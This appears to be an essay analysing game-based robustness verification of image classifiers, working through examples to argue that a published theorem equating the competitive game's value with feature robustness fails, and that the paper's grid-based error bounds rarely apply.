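G(λ, α) = min { ‖α′ − α‖ + F(α′) : α′ differs from α only within λ }.

Player I maximises in the top line and Player II minimises in the bottom one. Player II must change the image, and the new image α′ must stay within the budget d of the original. If α is already in the target class, G is instead 0, because no further change is needed. If no change within λ alone leads to an adversarial example within the budget, G(λ, α) is instead just above d.

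The recursion lets Player II stop partway, after which Player I chooses again, but stopping partway never reduces the total distance. Suppose the nearest adversarial example within the chosen feature is at distance 3. Going straight to it gives a total of exactly 3. If Player II instead first makes a change of size 1 in that feature, Player I can pick the same feature again. By the triangle inequality, the nearest adversarial example in that feature is now at least 2 away, since otherwise the two changes together would lead to one less than 3 from the starting point. The total is therefore at least 3. If another feature would now require Player II to go further, Player I picks that one and the total is higher.

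The same argument works for any number of partial changes. (On the grid, an endless series of changes is no cheaper, because each change costs at least one grid step.) So let r(λ) be the distance from the original image to the nearest adversarial example that differs from it only within λ, or just above d if there is none within the budget. Then

F(α) = max { r(λ) : λ is a feature }.

To compute the game's value, we find the smallest change within each feature that causes misclassification, then take the largest of these distances. Wu and colleagues mention a "simpler variant" of the problem that involves one feature at a time, but omit its formula for lack of space. The variant has the same value as the recursive definition, by the triangle inequality.

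In the formula, Player II can make a whole change at once. The game allows only one grid step per turn, so Player I could switch features before Player II has finished the change. The values below assume that Player I keeps to one feature.

### Sky, trees, cat and grass

Wu and colleagues illustrate feature robustness with a picture divided into sky, trees, a cat and grass. They measure distance by the number of changed pixels. An attacker who can change any pixel must change two, so the safe radius is 2. An attacker who must stay within one feature has to change three pixels in the sky, four in the trees, three in the cat or five in the grass. The two changed pixels in the nearest adversarial example must therefore lie in different features. A hostile Player I picks the grass, so the competitive value is 5.

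What this means for an attacker depends on the budget d that the search considers and on the distance d′, at most d, that the attacker can actually afford. Wu and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| d | d′ | Competitive value | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | any | just above 4 | A robust feature exists: no change to the grass within the budget works |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | All features are fragile: the attacker succeeds in any of them |
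| 10 | 4 | 5 | The attack is controllable: it fails if the attacker must stay in the grass |

An attacker who can change four pixels in the grass fails whether d is 4 or 10. Searching with d = 10 only adds that five pixels would be enough. An attacker who can change one pixel fails everywhere, so the other player has nothing to control.

### A linear classifier with four inputs

A linear classifier makes it possible to compute both values by hand. Suppose the margin is 6 at the original input, and changing the four inputs by x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ turns it into

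6 − 3x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃ − 2x₄.

The attacker has to bring this down to zero. Inputs 1 and 2 form one feature, and inputs 3 and 4 form the other. For simplicity, each input can move any distance.

In L1, the smallest attack changes only the input with the largest weight, input 1, which has to move by 6 / 3 = 2. Within the feature {3, 4}, the largest weight is 2, so the distance is 3. In L∞, the distance is the same whether the attacker moves one input or all of them by a given amount. The weights of all four inputs add up to 8, so the distance is 6 / 8 = 0.75, while either feature alone has a total weight of 4 and needs a distance of 1.5. In L2, the best attack moves each input in proportion to its weight, and the distance is 6 divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For all four inputs this is 6 / √18, or about 1.41.

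| Distance | Within {1, 2} | Within {3, 4} | Competitive value | Cooperative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| L2 | 1.90 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 1.41 |
| L∞ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

In L1, the cooperative value equals the smaller of the two distances within a feature, because the best attack changes only one input. In L2 and L∞, the nearest adversarial example changes both features and is closer than any that changes only one.

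### The same network, divided differently

If inputs 1 and 3 are instead in one feature and inputs 2 and 4 are in the other, the competitive value rises from 2.12 to 2.68, while the network, the input and the cooperative value stay the same. The feature {2, 4} contains the smallest weight and one of the middle ones, so the L2 distance within it is 6 / √5 = 2.68.

| Features | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
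| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 2 | 1.41 | 0.75 |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 3 | 2.12 | 1.5 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 3 | 2.68 | 2 |
| {1}, {2}, {3} and {4} | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With a single feature, Player I has no choice to make and the competitive value is the safe radius, as Wu and colleagues point out. Splitting a feature can raise the competitive value but never lower it, because an attacker who can change only part of a feature can do no more than one who can change all of it. Dividing the input more finely can therefore produce a high value for a network. If a harmless pixel, such as pixel 4 in the four-pixel image, is a feature of its own, the competitive value is "beyond budget", however fragile the rest of the image is.

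The saliency maps that Wu and colleagues use to form features also tend to raise the competitive value. Ranking the four inputs by influence and cutting the list in half gives {1, 3} and {2, 4} (or, equivalently, {1, 4} and {2, 3}). For a linear classifier, this grouping yields the highest competitive value of any division into groups of equal size, because it puts the weakest inputs in one feature. A competitive value computed from saliency features is therefore likely to make the network look more robust than other groupings would, and two such values are comparable only if the features are the same.

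### Why the competitive value is not a safety radius

Any adversarial example confined to one feature is also available to an attacker who may change anything, so the competitive value can never be smaller than the safe radius. Wu and colleagues state this inequality, but they also call feature robustness a "relative safety radius", within which adversarial examples are "controllable". The name can mislead, because there may be many adversarial examples within that distance. An engineer who took the 2.68 above for a safe L2 radius would claim almost twice the true distance.

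The gap can be much larger. A network might change its answer only if pixels 1 and 3 both brighten by at least 0.05, which gives it a safe radius of 0.05 in L∞. If the two pixels belong to different features, no change within one feature can cause misclassification, so the competitive value exceeds any budget.

A proven lower bound on the competitive value therefore gives no lower bound on the safe radius. An upper bound on the competitive value also applies to the safe radius, which is never larger. But the smallest of the distances r(λ) is a tighter upper bound than the largest, and an ordinary attack on the whole image may find an even tighter one.

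### When something confines the attacker to one feature

The competitive value does give a guarantee if the attacker can change only one feature and the defender decides which one. Suppose a network reads several sensors, each sensor's readings form a feature, and an engineer can protect all but one of the sensors against tampering. The engineer is then Player I, and for a given input the best choice is to leave the sensor with the largest r(λ) exposed. The network then withstands tampering up to a distance equal to the competitive value.

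If any part of this scenario changes, a different distance is needed. For example, if the attacker picks the sensor, the relevant distance is the smallest r(λ) instead of the largest, which is 3 rather than 5 in the picture with the cat.

The engineer also has to choose before the inputs arrive, whereas Player I chooses separately for each input. Suppose tampering with sensor A needs a change of 5 on the first input and 1 on the second, while tampering with sensor B needs 2 on the first and 4 on the second. Player I would expose A on the first input and B on the second, so the competitive values are 5 and 4. The engineer has to expose the same sensor on both inputs, so the best available guarantee is 2, from exposing B, since exposing A guarantees only 1.

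The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who can change several features together, even if each is robust on its own. Wu and colleagues overlook this when they write that no adversarial example is possible if manipulations stay within the robust features. Their claim holds for one robust feature at a time. The linear classifier, with each input as its own feature and an L2 budget of 2.5, is a counterexample to the broader claim. Changing only input 2 requires a distance of 6, and changing only input 3 or only input 4 requires 3, so all three features are robust. An attacker who may change all three needs a distance of only 6 / √(1 + 4 + 4) = 2, which is within the budget.

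The condition that something confines the attacker is hard to meet for photographs. An attacker can change pixels on both sides of a superpixel's edge, and a group of pixels with similar saliency may be scattered across the whole image. These features also differ between images, so no fixed barrier could match them.

Where there is a real barrier, an ordinary verifier can handle it directly, without a game. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) describes queries that specify which inputs may change and by how much. An engineer can run such queries on one sensor with increasingly large changes to bracket its r(λ), then repeat this for the other sensors. The competitive value is the largest of the results.

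The competitive game does not appear much in the authors' own later work either. *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019), which extends the method to video, uses only the cooperative game.

### Reading the distances as an explanation

The other possible use is to find which regions of an image the decision depends on. If a tiny change to the cat alters the class but it takes a large change to the grass to do the same, the network seems to rely more on the cat. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) makes a good case for measuring relevance this way. Many explanation methods paint a region in a reference colour to "remove" it, then measure how much the output changes. If that colour is black, bright pixels change a lot and dark ones hardly at all, so these methods may overlook a black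 dog. Finding the smallest change to a region that causes misclassification avoids this problem because it needs no reference colour.

Hsieh and colleagues' method can also show why the network did not choose a particular class. For a handwritten 7, it highlights the upper left when the target is 9, since a few white pixels there would close the loop. When the target is 2, it highlights the lower right, where an added stroke would complete the 2.

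For this purpose, though, we need the whole list of distances. The competitive value is only the largest of them, and it belongs to the region that matters least on its own. Here it is 5, the distance for the grass, and we can't work out the distance for the cat from it.

Even the full list can mislead if the regions differ in size. Suppose every pixel has the same weight in a linear classifier. A region of 400 pixels then has half the L2 distance of a region of 100 pixels and a quarter of its L∞ distance. The two distances are equal only in L1. A large patch of sky could therefore look more important than a small face just because it is larger.

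The most serious objection is that regions can matter together without mattering separately. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) states as a formal proposition that two features may be "individually irrelevant yet jointly critical". In the earlier linear classifier with the features {1, 2} and {3, 4}, if each input can change by up to 1.1, neither feature alone can change the class, because its inputs would each have to change by 1.5. Someone who tested the features one at a time would conclude that the decision depends on neither, but when both features change together, each input needs to change by only 0.75.

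### Explanations that let everything else change

Hsieh and colleagues avoid part of this problem with two games that closely resemble those of Wu and colleagues. An explainer chooses at most K inputs, and an attacker looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. In their adversarial game, the attacker may change all the other inputs at once but not the chosen ones, and the explainer tries to make the smallest successful change as large as possible. In their co-operative game, the attacker may change only the chosen inputs, and both players want the change to be small.

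With K = 1 and L2 distance, the explainer in the adversarial game for our linear classifier protects input 1. This raises the attacker's distance from 1.41 to 2, while protecting input 2 raises it only to 1.46, and protecting input 3 or 4 raises it to 1.60. The limit K replaces a fixed partition, so the answer depends on K but no longer on how somebody divided the image.

Finding the best set is hard, and adding inputs one at a time again misses those that matter only in combination. Hsieh and colleagues therefore judge each candidate by its average contribution when it joins random groups of other inputs. They compared their explanations with those of other methods on 100 random examples per dataset, using the area under the curve of attack distances as K grows. On MNIST, protecting the pixels that their method chose gave an area of 98.0, against 93.2 for the best competing method and 64.4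 for randomly ranked pixels. They acknowledge that they designed the method to do well on this measure. They also estimated all the distances with an attack, so the distances are upper bounds and the explanations have no guarantee.

Min Wu, first author on the game paper, later worked on explanations that do come with a guarantee. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) looks for a set of pixels that, if kept fixed, guarantees the network's answer even when all the other pixels change together by up to a chosen amount. The program goes through the pixels one by one, using a verifier to check whether the class could change if the current pixel joined those already free to change. If it could, the pixel stays fixed as part of the explanation.

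The size of an explanation depends on the order of the pixels. For the linear classifier and changes of up to 1.1, going through the inputs from 1 to 4 frees inputs 1 and 2, which together lower the margin by at most 4.4. Adding input 3 or input 4 would bring the total to 6.6, more than the margin of 6, so the explanation is {3, 4}. Starting with the least influential input frees 2, 3 and 4, with a total of 5.5, and the explanation is just {1}. Both explanations are minimal, since neither can lose a member, but the second is half the size. To keep explanations small, *VeriX* orders the pixels by how sensitive the output is to them.

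Wu, Wu and Barrett also give a reason to distrust explanations built from whole image segments. They divided a handwritten 2 into three segments by colour. A person would point to the strokes and ignore the background, as would a method that picks the most prominent segments. The *VeriX* explanation includes some black background pixels as well, because white pixels on the left or in the middle could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3. If the entire background is one segment, the explanation cannot show which parts of it matter.

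Since then, the main difficulty has been the size of the networks. Exact verifiers are too slow for large networks, and checking pixels one at a time takes many queries. Boumazouza and colleagues use a fast, incomplete verifier that bounds the network's output with linear functions. These bounds give each pixel a worst-case contribution, and the method frees a batch of pixels at once if their contributions add up to less than the margin, much as in the sum of 5.5 above. They report the first formal explanations of this kind for a ResNet (a common type of deep image classifier) on CIFAR-10. Because the bounds are looser than those of an exact verifier, an explanation may contain pixels it does not need.

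De Palma and colleagues deal with queries that a verifier cannot settle in time. The usual practice is to keep every unsettled pixel in the explanation. On a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, this produced an explanation that covered a large part of a handwritten digit and was of little use to a reader. They instead sort the pixels into those the verifier has proved irrelevant, those for which it has found a counterexample, and those that remain unknown. The pixels with counterexamples covered only a small part of the image and pointed to a recognisable way of turning the digit into another.

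## Choosing the feature once or at every turn

In the definition of feature robustness, Player I picks a feature once, and Player II must cause a misclassification by changing that feature alone. In the game Wu and colleagues define, however, Player I picks again after every atomic manipulation. Cooperating players need to be able to switch features whenever the nearest adversarial example changes more than one. But switching also gives a hostile Player I new ways to block an attack, so the value of the competitive game can be far above the feature robustness.

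A two-pixel image is enough to show this. The example follows from the published definitions and does not come from a published criticism of the paper.

### An image with two pixels

Suppose an image has two grey pixels, both at 0.5, and each pixel is its own feature. The grid step is 0.1, and the budget is an L1 distance of five steps. The pair (a, b) denotes the image in which pixel 1 has moved by a steps and pixel 2 by b steps, with negative numbers for darkening, so the original is (0, 0). Of the 61 images within the budget, the network misclassifies only (1, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 4).

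The nearest of these is (1, 1), two steps away, so the cooperative value is 2. If Player I chooses a feature only once, Player II needs three steps in pixel 1 to reach (3, 0), or four steps in pixel 2 to reach (0, 4). Player I picks pixel 2, and the value is 4.

Now suppose Player I chooses at every turn. Player II can finish an attack only from an image that is one step away from a misclassified one:

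| Misclassified image | One step away in pixel 1 | One step away in pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) and (2, 1) | (1, 0) and (1, 2) |
| (3, 0) | (2, 0) and (4, 0) | (3, −1) and (3, 1) |
| (0, 4) | (−1, 4) and (1, 4) | (0, 3) and (0, 5) |

These twelve images are all different, and none is dangerous in both pixels. From (1, 0), for example, brightening pixel 2 leads to the misclassified (1, 1), but changing pixel 1 leads only to (0, 0) or (2, 0), which the network classifies correctly. Player I can therefore always name a harmless pixel, which is pixel 2 for the six images in the middle column, pixel 1 for the six in the last column, and either pixel for any other image.

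A play might begin with Player I naming pixel 1 and Player II brightening it, which gives (1, 0). Player II now needs pixel 2, so Player I names pixel 1 again. Player II moves to (2, 0), one step short of (3, 0). Player I then switches to pixel 2, and Player II brightens it, giving (2, 1). From there Player II could reach (1, 1) by darkening pixel 1, so Player I names pixel 2 again.

No sequence of moves lets Player II reach an adversarial example, so every play either exceeds the budget or never ends. If endless plays count as "beyond budget", as they should, the value is also beyond budget. The same network and the same two features therefore give a value of 4 under one rule and more than 5 under the other.

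The recursive formula for feature robustness also lets Player I choose more than once, but it gives 4 here because Player II can go from (0, 0) to (0, 4) in one move. In the game, Player I can interrupt this change at (0, 3).

### Do isolated points make the difference?

The gap remains when each of the three isolated misclassified images becomes a small solid region and the grid becomes finer, so it is not an artefact of a coarse grid. Suppose each point becomes an upright square that extends a quarter of the old step in every direction, and the new grid step is a quarter of the old one. Each square then contains nine grid images. Measured in old steps, the cooperative value is 1.5, since the nearest corner is (0.75, 0.75), and the value with one choice of feature is 3.75. The value with a new choice at every turn is still beyond budget.

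Player I's defence works because an image outside an upright square can be next to it in at most one pixel. To enter the square by changing one pixel, Player II must already have the other pixel within the square's range, and if both pixels are within range, the image is already inside. The three squares are also too far apart for any image to be next to two of them. None of this depends on the grid step, so making the grid finer does not close the gap.

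Such a network can exist because ReLU networks can compute any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces, including a margin that is negative only inside these three squares.

### Switching can only raise the value

A Player I who may switch features can also decide not to. Suppose Player I names the feature with the largest r(λ) on every turn. The image then never differs from the original outside that feature, so Player II cannot reach an adversarial example closer than r(λ). The value with switching is therefore at least the feature robustness. Since feature robustness is at least the safe radius on the grid, the three values always have the same order:

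cooperative value ≤ value with one choice ≤ value with a choice at every turn.

In the two-pixel example they are 2, 4 and beyond 5.

Because of this order, an upper bound on the value with switching is also an upper bound on feature robustness, but a lower bound may not carry over. Proving that the switching value exceeds 5 does not show whether Player II can succeed within one pixel. Under Wu and colleagues' three cases, a value beyond the budget means that at least one feature is robust. Drawing that conclusion from the switching value would be wrong in the example, because three steps in pixel 1 or four in pixel 2 are enough to cause misclassification.

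Real situations that fit the switching game are also hard to find. For the game to apply, the engineer who can leave one sensor exposed would have to watch each small act of tampering and expose a different sensor before the next one, without undoing any earlier tampering.

### Why the linear classifier hides the problem

For the linear classifier with margin 6 − 3x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃ − 2x₄ and features {1, 2} and {3, 4}, letting Player I switch features between turns does not change the value. Each feature contains an input with a weight of at least 2, so whichever feature Player I names, Player II can lower the margin by at least 2 for each unit of L1 distance. The margin therefore reaches zero by distance 3. Player I can force a distance of 3 by naming {3, 4} on every turn, so both rules give 3.

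In L∞, Player II can always move whichever input in the named feature has moved less. No input then has to move farther than 1.5 until both inputs in its feature have moved by 1.5. The weights in each feature add up to 4, so those two changes alone lower the margin by 6. The value is again 1.5 under both rules.

L2 takes slightly more work. Player II moves the inputs within each feature in proportion to their weights. If the total change is t₁ in the first feature and t₂ in the second, the margin falls by √10 · t₁ + √8 · t₂, which is at least √8 · (t₁ + t₂). It therefore reaches zero by the time t₁ + t₂ is 6 / √8, or about 2.12. The L2 distance of the combined change is never more than t₁ + t₂, so switching cannot push it above 2.12. (On a grid, Player II can follow these proportions only approximately, so this result holds up to rounding.)

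In a linear classifier, a step has the same effect regardless of earlier steps, so Player II never loses progress when Player I switches features. In the two-pixel example, however, moving pixel 1 from 2 to 3 causes misclassification only if pixel 2 is at 0, so Player I can stop this attack by making Player II change pixel 2 first.

Image classifiers are not linear, so the two values can differ for them. The gap may be small in practice, though, because large features make Player I's defence harder. A feature is harmless only if no change within it completes the attack, and when a CIFAR-10 photograph of 1,024 pixels is divided into ten features, each contains about a hundred pixels. Wu and colleagues do not compare the two values on any image, so their results do not show how large the gap is.

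### Where the proof of Theorem 4 fails

Theorem 4 in Wu and colleagues' paper states that the value of the competitive game equals feature robustness on the grid. The proof treats each direction of the equality separately.

The first part builds a play from the features and atomic manipulations that achieve the optimal feature robustness. At each turn, Player I chooses the feature of an unused manipulation, and Player II carries out that manipulation. Wu and colleagues then infer one inequality from the fact that both players' strategies are optimal.

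For the two-pixel image, this construction gives a play in which Player I names pixel 2 four times and Player II brightens it each time, with a payoff of 4. The rules allow this play, but that alone does not bound the value of a competitive game, because either player may prefer to deviate from it. At (0, 3), for example, Player I does better by naming pixel 1. In the cooperative game, one play that reaches an adversarial example is enough to give an upper bound on the value, because both players want the smallest possible payoff.

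The second part relies on the claim that the order of the manipulations does not matter, because the payoff is the distance between the last image and the original. Since the game covers all possible manipulations, Wu and colleagues conclude that its value satisfies the other inequality.

The order of moves does not affect the payoff, but Player II also has to reach the image, and after the first step towards (1, 1) Player I can name the pixel that has already moved. The proof counts every image that some play can reach, but it should count only the images that Player II can reach against Player I's opposition. The order is irrelevant only if Player I does not react to the moves.

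The same mistake is visible in the formulas. With one choice of feature and four moves by Player II, the calculation is

max min min min min,

while a new choice at every turn makes it

max min max min max min max min.

The proof treats the two expressions as equal, but each extra maximum gives Player I another chance to raise the value. It therefore shows only that the game's value is at least the feature robustness, since Player I can always name the same feature. The theorem about the cooperative game does not depend on this step and still holds.

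The disagreement in this example would disappear if the recursive formula for feature robustness also limited Player II to one grid step between choices, because the two-pixel image would then be beyond budget under the formula as well. But the formula would no longer measure the smallest successful change within a feature, which the picture with the cat and the grass illustrates. It would also still disagree with the game in L2, because the formula adds up the lengths of the moves while the game measures the final distance. Suppose two pixels form a single feature and the only adversarial example is at (2, 1). Even if Player II may move both pixels at once, the shortest route has moves of length 1.41 and 1, a total of 2.41, while the final distance is √5, or about 2.24.

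The manuscript accepted by the journal *Theoretical Computer Science* contains the same proof. Neither Lancaster University's nor the University of Liverpool's record for Wu and colleagues' paper lists an erratum, although Lancaster's includes a notice that the published version may include later changes.

### Two ways to repair the game

The simplest way to fix the competitive game is to have Player I choose a feature on the first turn and keep it for the rest of the play. Player II then searches alone, so each feature gives a small cooperative game. By the theorem on the cooperative game, each of these searches finds r(λ) on the grid, and Player I chooses the feature with the largest r(λ).

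Choosing the feature once also makes the problem smaller. For the four-pixel image with two rows as features, the full grid contains 1,281 images within the budget. Changing a single row gives 81 images, and both sets of 81 include the original, so the two searches together cover 161 images.

Alternatively, Player I could choose a feature at every turn if Player II could change that feature by any number of grid steps in one move. This game follows the recursive formula, and by the triangle inequality its value is again the same as when Player I chooses only once. But it has many more possible moves per turn, and Player I gains nothing from the later choices.

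### Which game the algorithms solve

Wu and colleagues use alpha-beta pruning to compute lower bounds in the competitive game. Their pseudocode tries every atomic manipulation within every feature, then repeats the whole procedure on each new image, starting with Player I's choice of feature and taking the maximum over all features. Their tree search for upper bounds also takes a maximum at each of Player I's turns. Both procedures therefore correspond to the game in which Player I chooses again at every turn.

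In the text around the pseudocode, Wu and colleagues explain that alpha-beta pruning uses one of its two numbers to store the safe radius of each feature and the other to store the feature robustness of the image. That is correct if the search stays within one feature until it ends, but the recursive call in the pseudocode does not stay within one feature.

The experiments, as described, also fit the game in which the feature is chosen once. In each round, the tree search improves an upper bound for every feature separately, and the program reports the largest. Alpha-beta pruning computes a lower bound for one feature at a time and updates the overall bound until it has covered them all. For a CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship, divided into ten features, the largest upper bound in L2 was 2.38 after the first round (feature 4), 1.94 after the second (feature 8) and 1.75 after the third (feature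 9). Each is the distance to an adversarial example that changes a single feature, so it is a valid upper bound on feature robustness even though Theorem 4 fails.

The lower bounds call for more caution because a lower bound could exceed the true feature robustness if the DeepGame software follows the pseudocode literally. If the software instead restricts each alpha-beta search to one feature, as this account suggests, the error in Theorem 4 does not affect the lower bounds. The two-pixel image would be a simple test of the code. If the program finds 4, it keeps Player I to one feature. If it finds nothing within the budget, it lets Player I switch features.

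## From a finite grid to a guarantee for all inputs

Both games search only grid images, but an attacker can also use the images in between. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes little difference to the cooperative game, because its value exceeds the true safe radius by at most half the diagonal of a grid cell. A cell is the small cube between neighbouring grid points. With n dimensions and sides of length τ, half its diagonal is

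h = ½ · n^(1/k) · τ,

where k is 1 for L1 and 2 for L2. In L∞, h is τ/2. The claim is then

value − h ≤ maximum safe radius ≤ value.

The right-hand inequality always holds, because an adversarial example on the grid is also one in the full input space. The left-hand inequality needs a condition on τ that, for images, almost always fails once the game has found an adversarial example, which is when one would want to know the error.

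### Every input lies near a grid point

To find the grid point nearest to an input, we round each dimension to the nearest grid value. This moves each dimension by at most τ/2, so the whole input moves by at most h.

| Distance | h | MNIST (784 dimensions) | CIFAR-10 (3,072 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | nτ/2 | 392τ | 1,536τ |
| L2 | √n · τ/2 | 14τ | 27.7τ |
| L∞ | τ/2 | 0.5τ | 0.5τ |

Wu and colleagues give a different reason. They infer that every point in a cell is within h of some corner because any two corners are at most 2h apart. This inference holds for cubes but not for all shapes. In an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, h is 0.5, but the centre is 0.58 from every corner.

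Their lemma also includes the claim that the grid points within the budget are enough to cover every input within the budget, which is false near the edge of the budget. For example, with two pixels, a step of 0.1 and an L2 budget of 0.14, the grid contains only the original image and its four neighbours, because moving both pixels by one step gives a distance of 0.141. An attacker can still move both pixels by 0.098, for a distance of 0.139. The nearest grid point within the budget is 0.098 from that image, which is more than h (0.071).

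This gap does not affect the error bound, which concerns only adversarial examples closer than the value minus h. Rounding such an example never takes it outside the budget. But the gap means that searching the grid up to distance d can support a guarantee only up to d − h.

A similar gap appears where pixel values reach 0 or 1. If a pixel starts at 0.93 and the step is 0.1, the grid value nearest to 0.99 is 1.03, which is not a valid pixel value. Wu and colleagues' algorithm clips such values to 1, which closes the gap as long as the search includes the extra images that clipping produces.

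### What a correct grid point has to guarantee

Checking a grid point helps verify nearby inputs only if the network treats them like the grid point. Wu and colleagues call a grid point a "misclassification aggregator" if the network misclassifies the grid point whenever it misclassifies any input within h of it. So if the network classifies such a grid point correctly, it also classifies every input within h of it correctly.

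If every grid point meets this condition, the error bound follows. Suppose an adversarial example were closer than the value minus h. The grid point nearest to that example would then be closer than the value, and by the condition the network would misclassify it. This is impossible because the value is the distance to the nearest misclassified grid point.

The argument works for untargeted games. In a targeted game, the adversarial example might be in the target class while the nearest grid point is in a third class, so that point does not count as adversarial. The condition on aggregators doesn't exclude this case, but the stronger condition that Wu and colleagues use to choose τ does.

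That stronger condition applies the margin test from the one-number networks to each grid point. If K is the largest sum of the Lipschitz constants of a grid point's class and a rival class, the class cannot change within h as long as

margin at the grid point > K · h.

Wu and colleagues write this condition as an upper limit of 2 · margin / K on the cell's diagonal. They allow equality, so a tie is possible. By their Theorem 1, if the condition holds at every grid point within the budget, the value is within h of the safe radius.

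In the four-pixel image, the margin falls by at most 0.8 per unit of L1 distance. With K = 0.8 and h = 0.2, each grid point needs a margin above 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The original image passes with a margin of 0.18, but brightening pixel 1 by one step lowers the margin to 0.10. That image fails, so the theorem does not apply with a grid step of 0.1.

### Why the condition fails once the game finds something

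A smaller step does not solve the problem. This conclusion comes from a short derivation using the paper's own definitions rather than from a published criticism.

Suppose the network misclassifies some grid point within the budget. The players can reach it from the original image one step at a time without leaving the budget. The original is correctly classified and the final point is not, so some correctly classified grid point along the way has a misclassified neighbour τ away. On MNIST in L2, if that correctly classified point were an aggregator, the network would correctly classify everything within 14τ of it, including the neighbour. The point is therefore not an aggregator, and the condition fails.

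The same happens whenever h is at least τ, which is the case in two or more dimensions under L1 and in four or more under L2. Reducing τ doesn't change this, because h shrinks by the same factor and the neighbour stays inside.

The Lipschitz condition fails even sooner. Suppose two neighbouring grid points are in classes A and B and, for simplicity, have the same K. A must lead B by at least K · h at the first point, and B must lead A by at least K · h at the second. (Wu and colleagues also allow equality.) The difference between the two confidences must therefore change by at least 2K · h over a distance of τ, but the Lipschitz constants limit the change to K · τ. In L2, the required change is 1.41 times the largest possible change in two dimensions, and 28 times for an MNIST image.

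In L∞, 2h equals τ, so the required change is the largest possible one. The condition can hold at two neighbouring grid points with different classes only if the margin falls at the maximal rate from one to the other, with a tie halfway between them. The first one-number network, with confidences 1 − x and x, can do this because its slope is constant. If the original input is 0.25 and the step is 0.1, the grid points on either side of the boundary are 0.45 and 0.55, and both meet the condition with equality. If the original input is 0.22, they are 0.42 and 0.52, and the second fails because its margin is only 0.04.

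Apart from such coincidences, Theorem 1 applies to images only when the network assigns every grid image within the budget to the original class. It can then certify that no adversarial example is closer than d − h. But if the game returns a distance, such as the 2.84 that Wu and colleagues found for a handwritten 4, the true radius may be smaller, and the theorem does not limit by how much.

Their Theorem 2 makes the same claim for feature robustness and has the same problem. Only the dimensions of one feature change at a time, so h is smaller. For a feature of 100 pixels, h is 5τ in L2, which is still large enough to include the neighbours.

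### How wrong the value can be

The conclusion can be true even when the condition fails. In the four-pixel image, the value is 0.3 and the true L1 radius is 0.225, so they differ by 0.075, which is within the claimed error of 0.2.

It can also be false. In the second one-number network from the beginning, the confidence in A is 0.8 up to x = 0.45 and falls to 0.2 at x = 0.55. Suppose it also dips from 0.8 at x = 0.265 to 0.44 at x = 0.325 and returns to 0.8 at x = 0.385. The dip has the same steepness as the later fall, 6, so K is still 12. The network now answers B for x between 0.315 and 0.335.

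With an original input of 0.2 and a step of 0.05, the nearest grid points to the dip are 0.30 and 0.35. The confidence in A is 0.59 at both, so neither fails and the search misses the dip. The first grid point that fails is 0.50, where the classes tie, so the game's value is 0.3. The true radius is 0.115, so the error is 0.185, more than seven times the promised 0.025.

A fine enough grid would contain a point inside the dip. More generally, the value approaches the safe radius as τ shrinks, provided the nearest adversarial example is on the edge of a region of some size and is not an isolated point. But this convergence doesn't bound the gap between the value and the safe radius for any particular τ.

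If an attacker can submit only ordinary digital images with 256 grey levels, a grid with a step of 1/255 contains every image the attacker can use. The game's exact value is then the exact safe radius against that attacker, and no Lipschitz constant is needed, but the game still has to be solved on an enormous grid.

### The same claim in other papers

Wicker and colleagues had used the idea more cautiously. Their theorem applies only when the game finds no adversarial example on the grid, and they suggest shrinking τ until the search either finds one or can certify that none exists. This sensible procedure avoids putting an error bound on any distance the search finds.

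However, its details need repair. Wicker and colleagues use each grid point to guarantee the inputs within an L1 distance of τ/2, but these regions cover only half of the space in two dimensions and 1/n! of it in n dimensions. They note that other distances would work if the regions cover the whole ball, and L∞ does so away from the rim.

The limit that Wicker and colleagues set on τ is also unusable, because it depends on the smallest change in confidence between any two inputs in different classes. In a continuous network, two inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close, and so can their confidences. The smallest change is therefore zero, and no positive step is small enough. They suggest estimating the smallest change from training and test images, but this gives a positive number, which is too large. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by using the margin at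 each grid point.

The version of the game paper accepted by *Theoretical Computer Science* has the same lemmas and theorem, and in its abstract Wu and colleagues still promise a bounded error assuming Lipschitz continuity. Huang presents the theorem unchanged in his slides. In their survey, Huang and colleagues repeat that "the error is bounded" but leave out the condition on the step. Lipschitz continuity alone is not enough, because the network with the dip is also Lipschitz continuous.

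Wu and Kwiatkowska state a weaker condition in their paper on video. It uses only the margin at the original video and limits the cell's diagonal to that margin divided by K, half of what the earlier paper allows for the same margin. In the example with the dip, the original margin is 0.6, so the condition allows a step of 0.6 / 12 = 0.05, at which the game misses the dip. The earlier paper's condition rules out this step because the margin at 0.30 is only 0.18, which limits the step to 0.03.

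Video adds another difficulty because Wu and Kwiatkowska measure distances between optical flows, while their Lipschitz condition concerns distances between videos. They note that the relation between the two distances depends on how an algorithm extracts the flow, but they do not pursue it. For a video of a hammer throw, they report a lower bound of 52.95 in L2 and call changes within it "absolutely safe". Justifying that claim would require the Lipschitz condition to hold at every grid point in the region and a way to convert one distance into the other.

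### A lower bound that does hold

The Lipschitz test is valid at any single grid point, whatever happens elsewhere on the grid. Let r be the distance from the original image to the nearest grid point that fails the test, either because the network misclassifies it or because its margin is at most K · h. Then

maximum safe radius ≥ r − h.

If an input is closer than r − h, its nearest grid point is closer than r. That grid point therefore passes the test, and the input has the same class. If every grid point within the budget passes, the bound is d − h.

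For the network with the dip, a step of 0.02 gives h = 0.01, so a grid point needs a margin above 0.12. The point 0.30 passes with a margin of 0.18, but the network misclassifies 0.32. Both r and the game's value are therefore 0.12, and the true radius must lie between 0.11 and 0.12. It is 0.115. Checking the 13 grid points within 0.12 of the original input is enough to establish these bounds, whereas a single test at the original input proves a radius of only 0.6 / 12 = 0.05.

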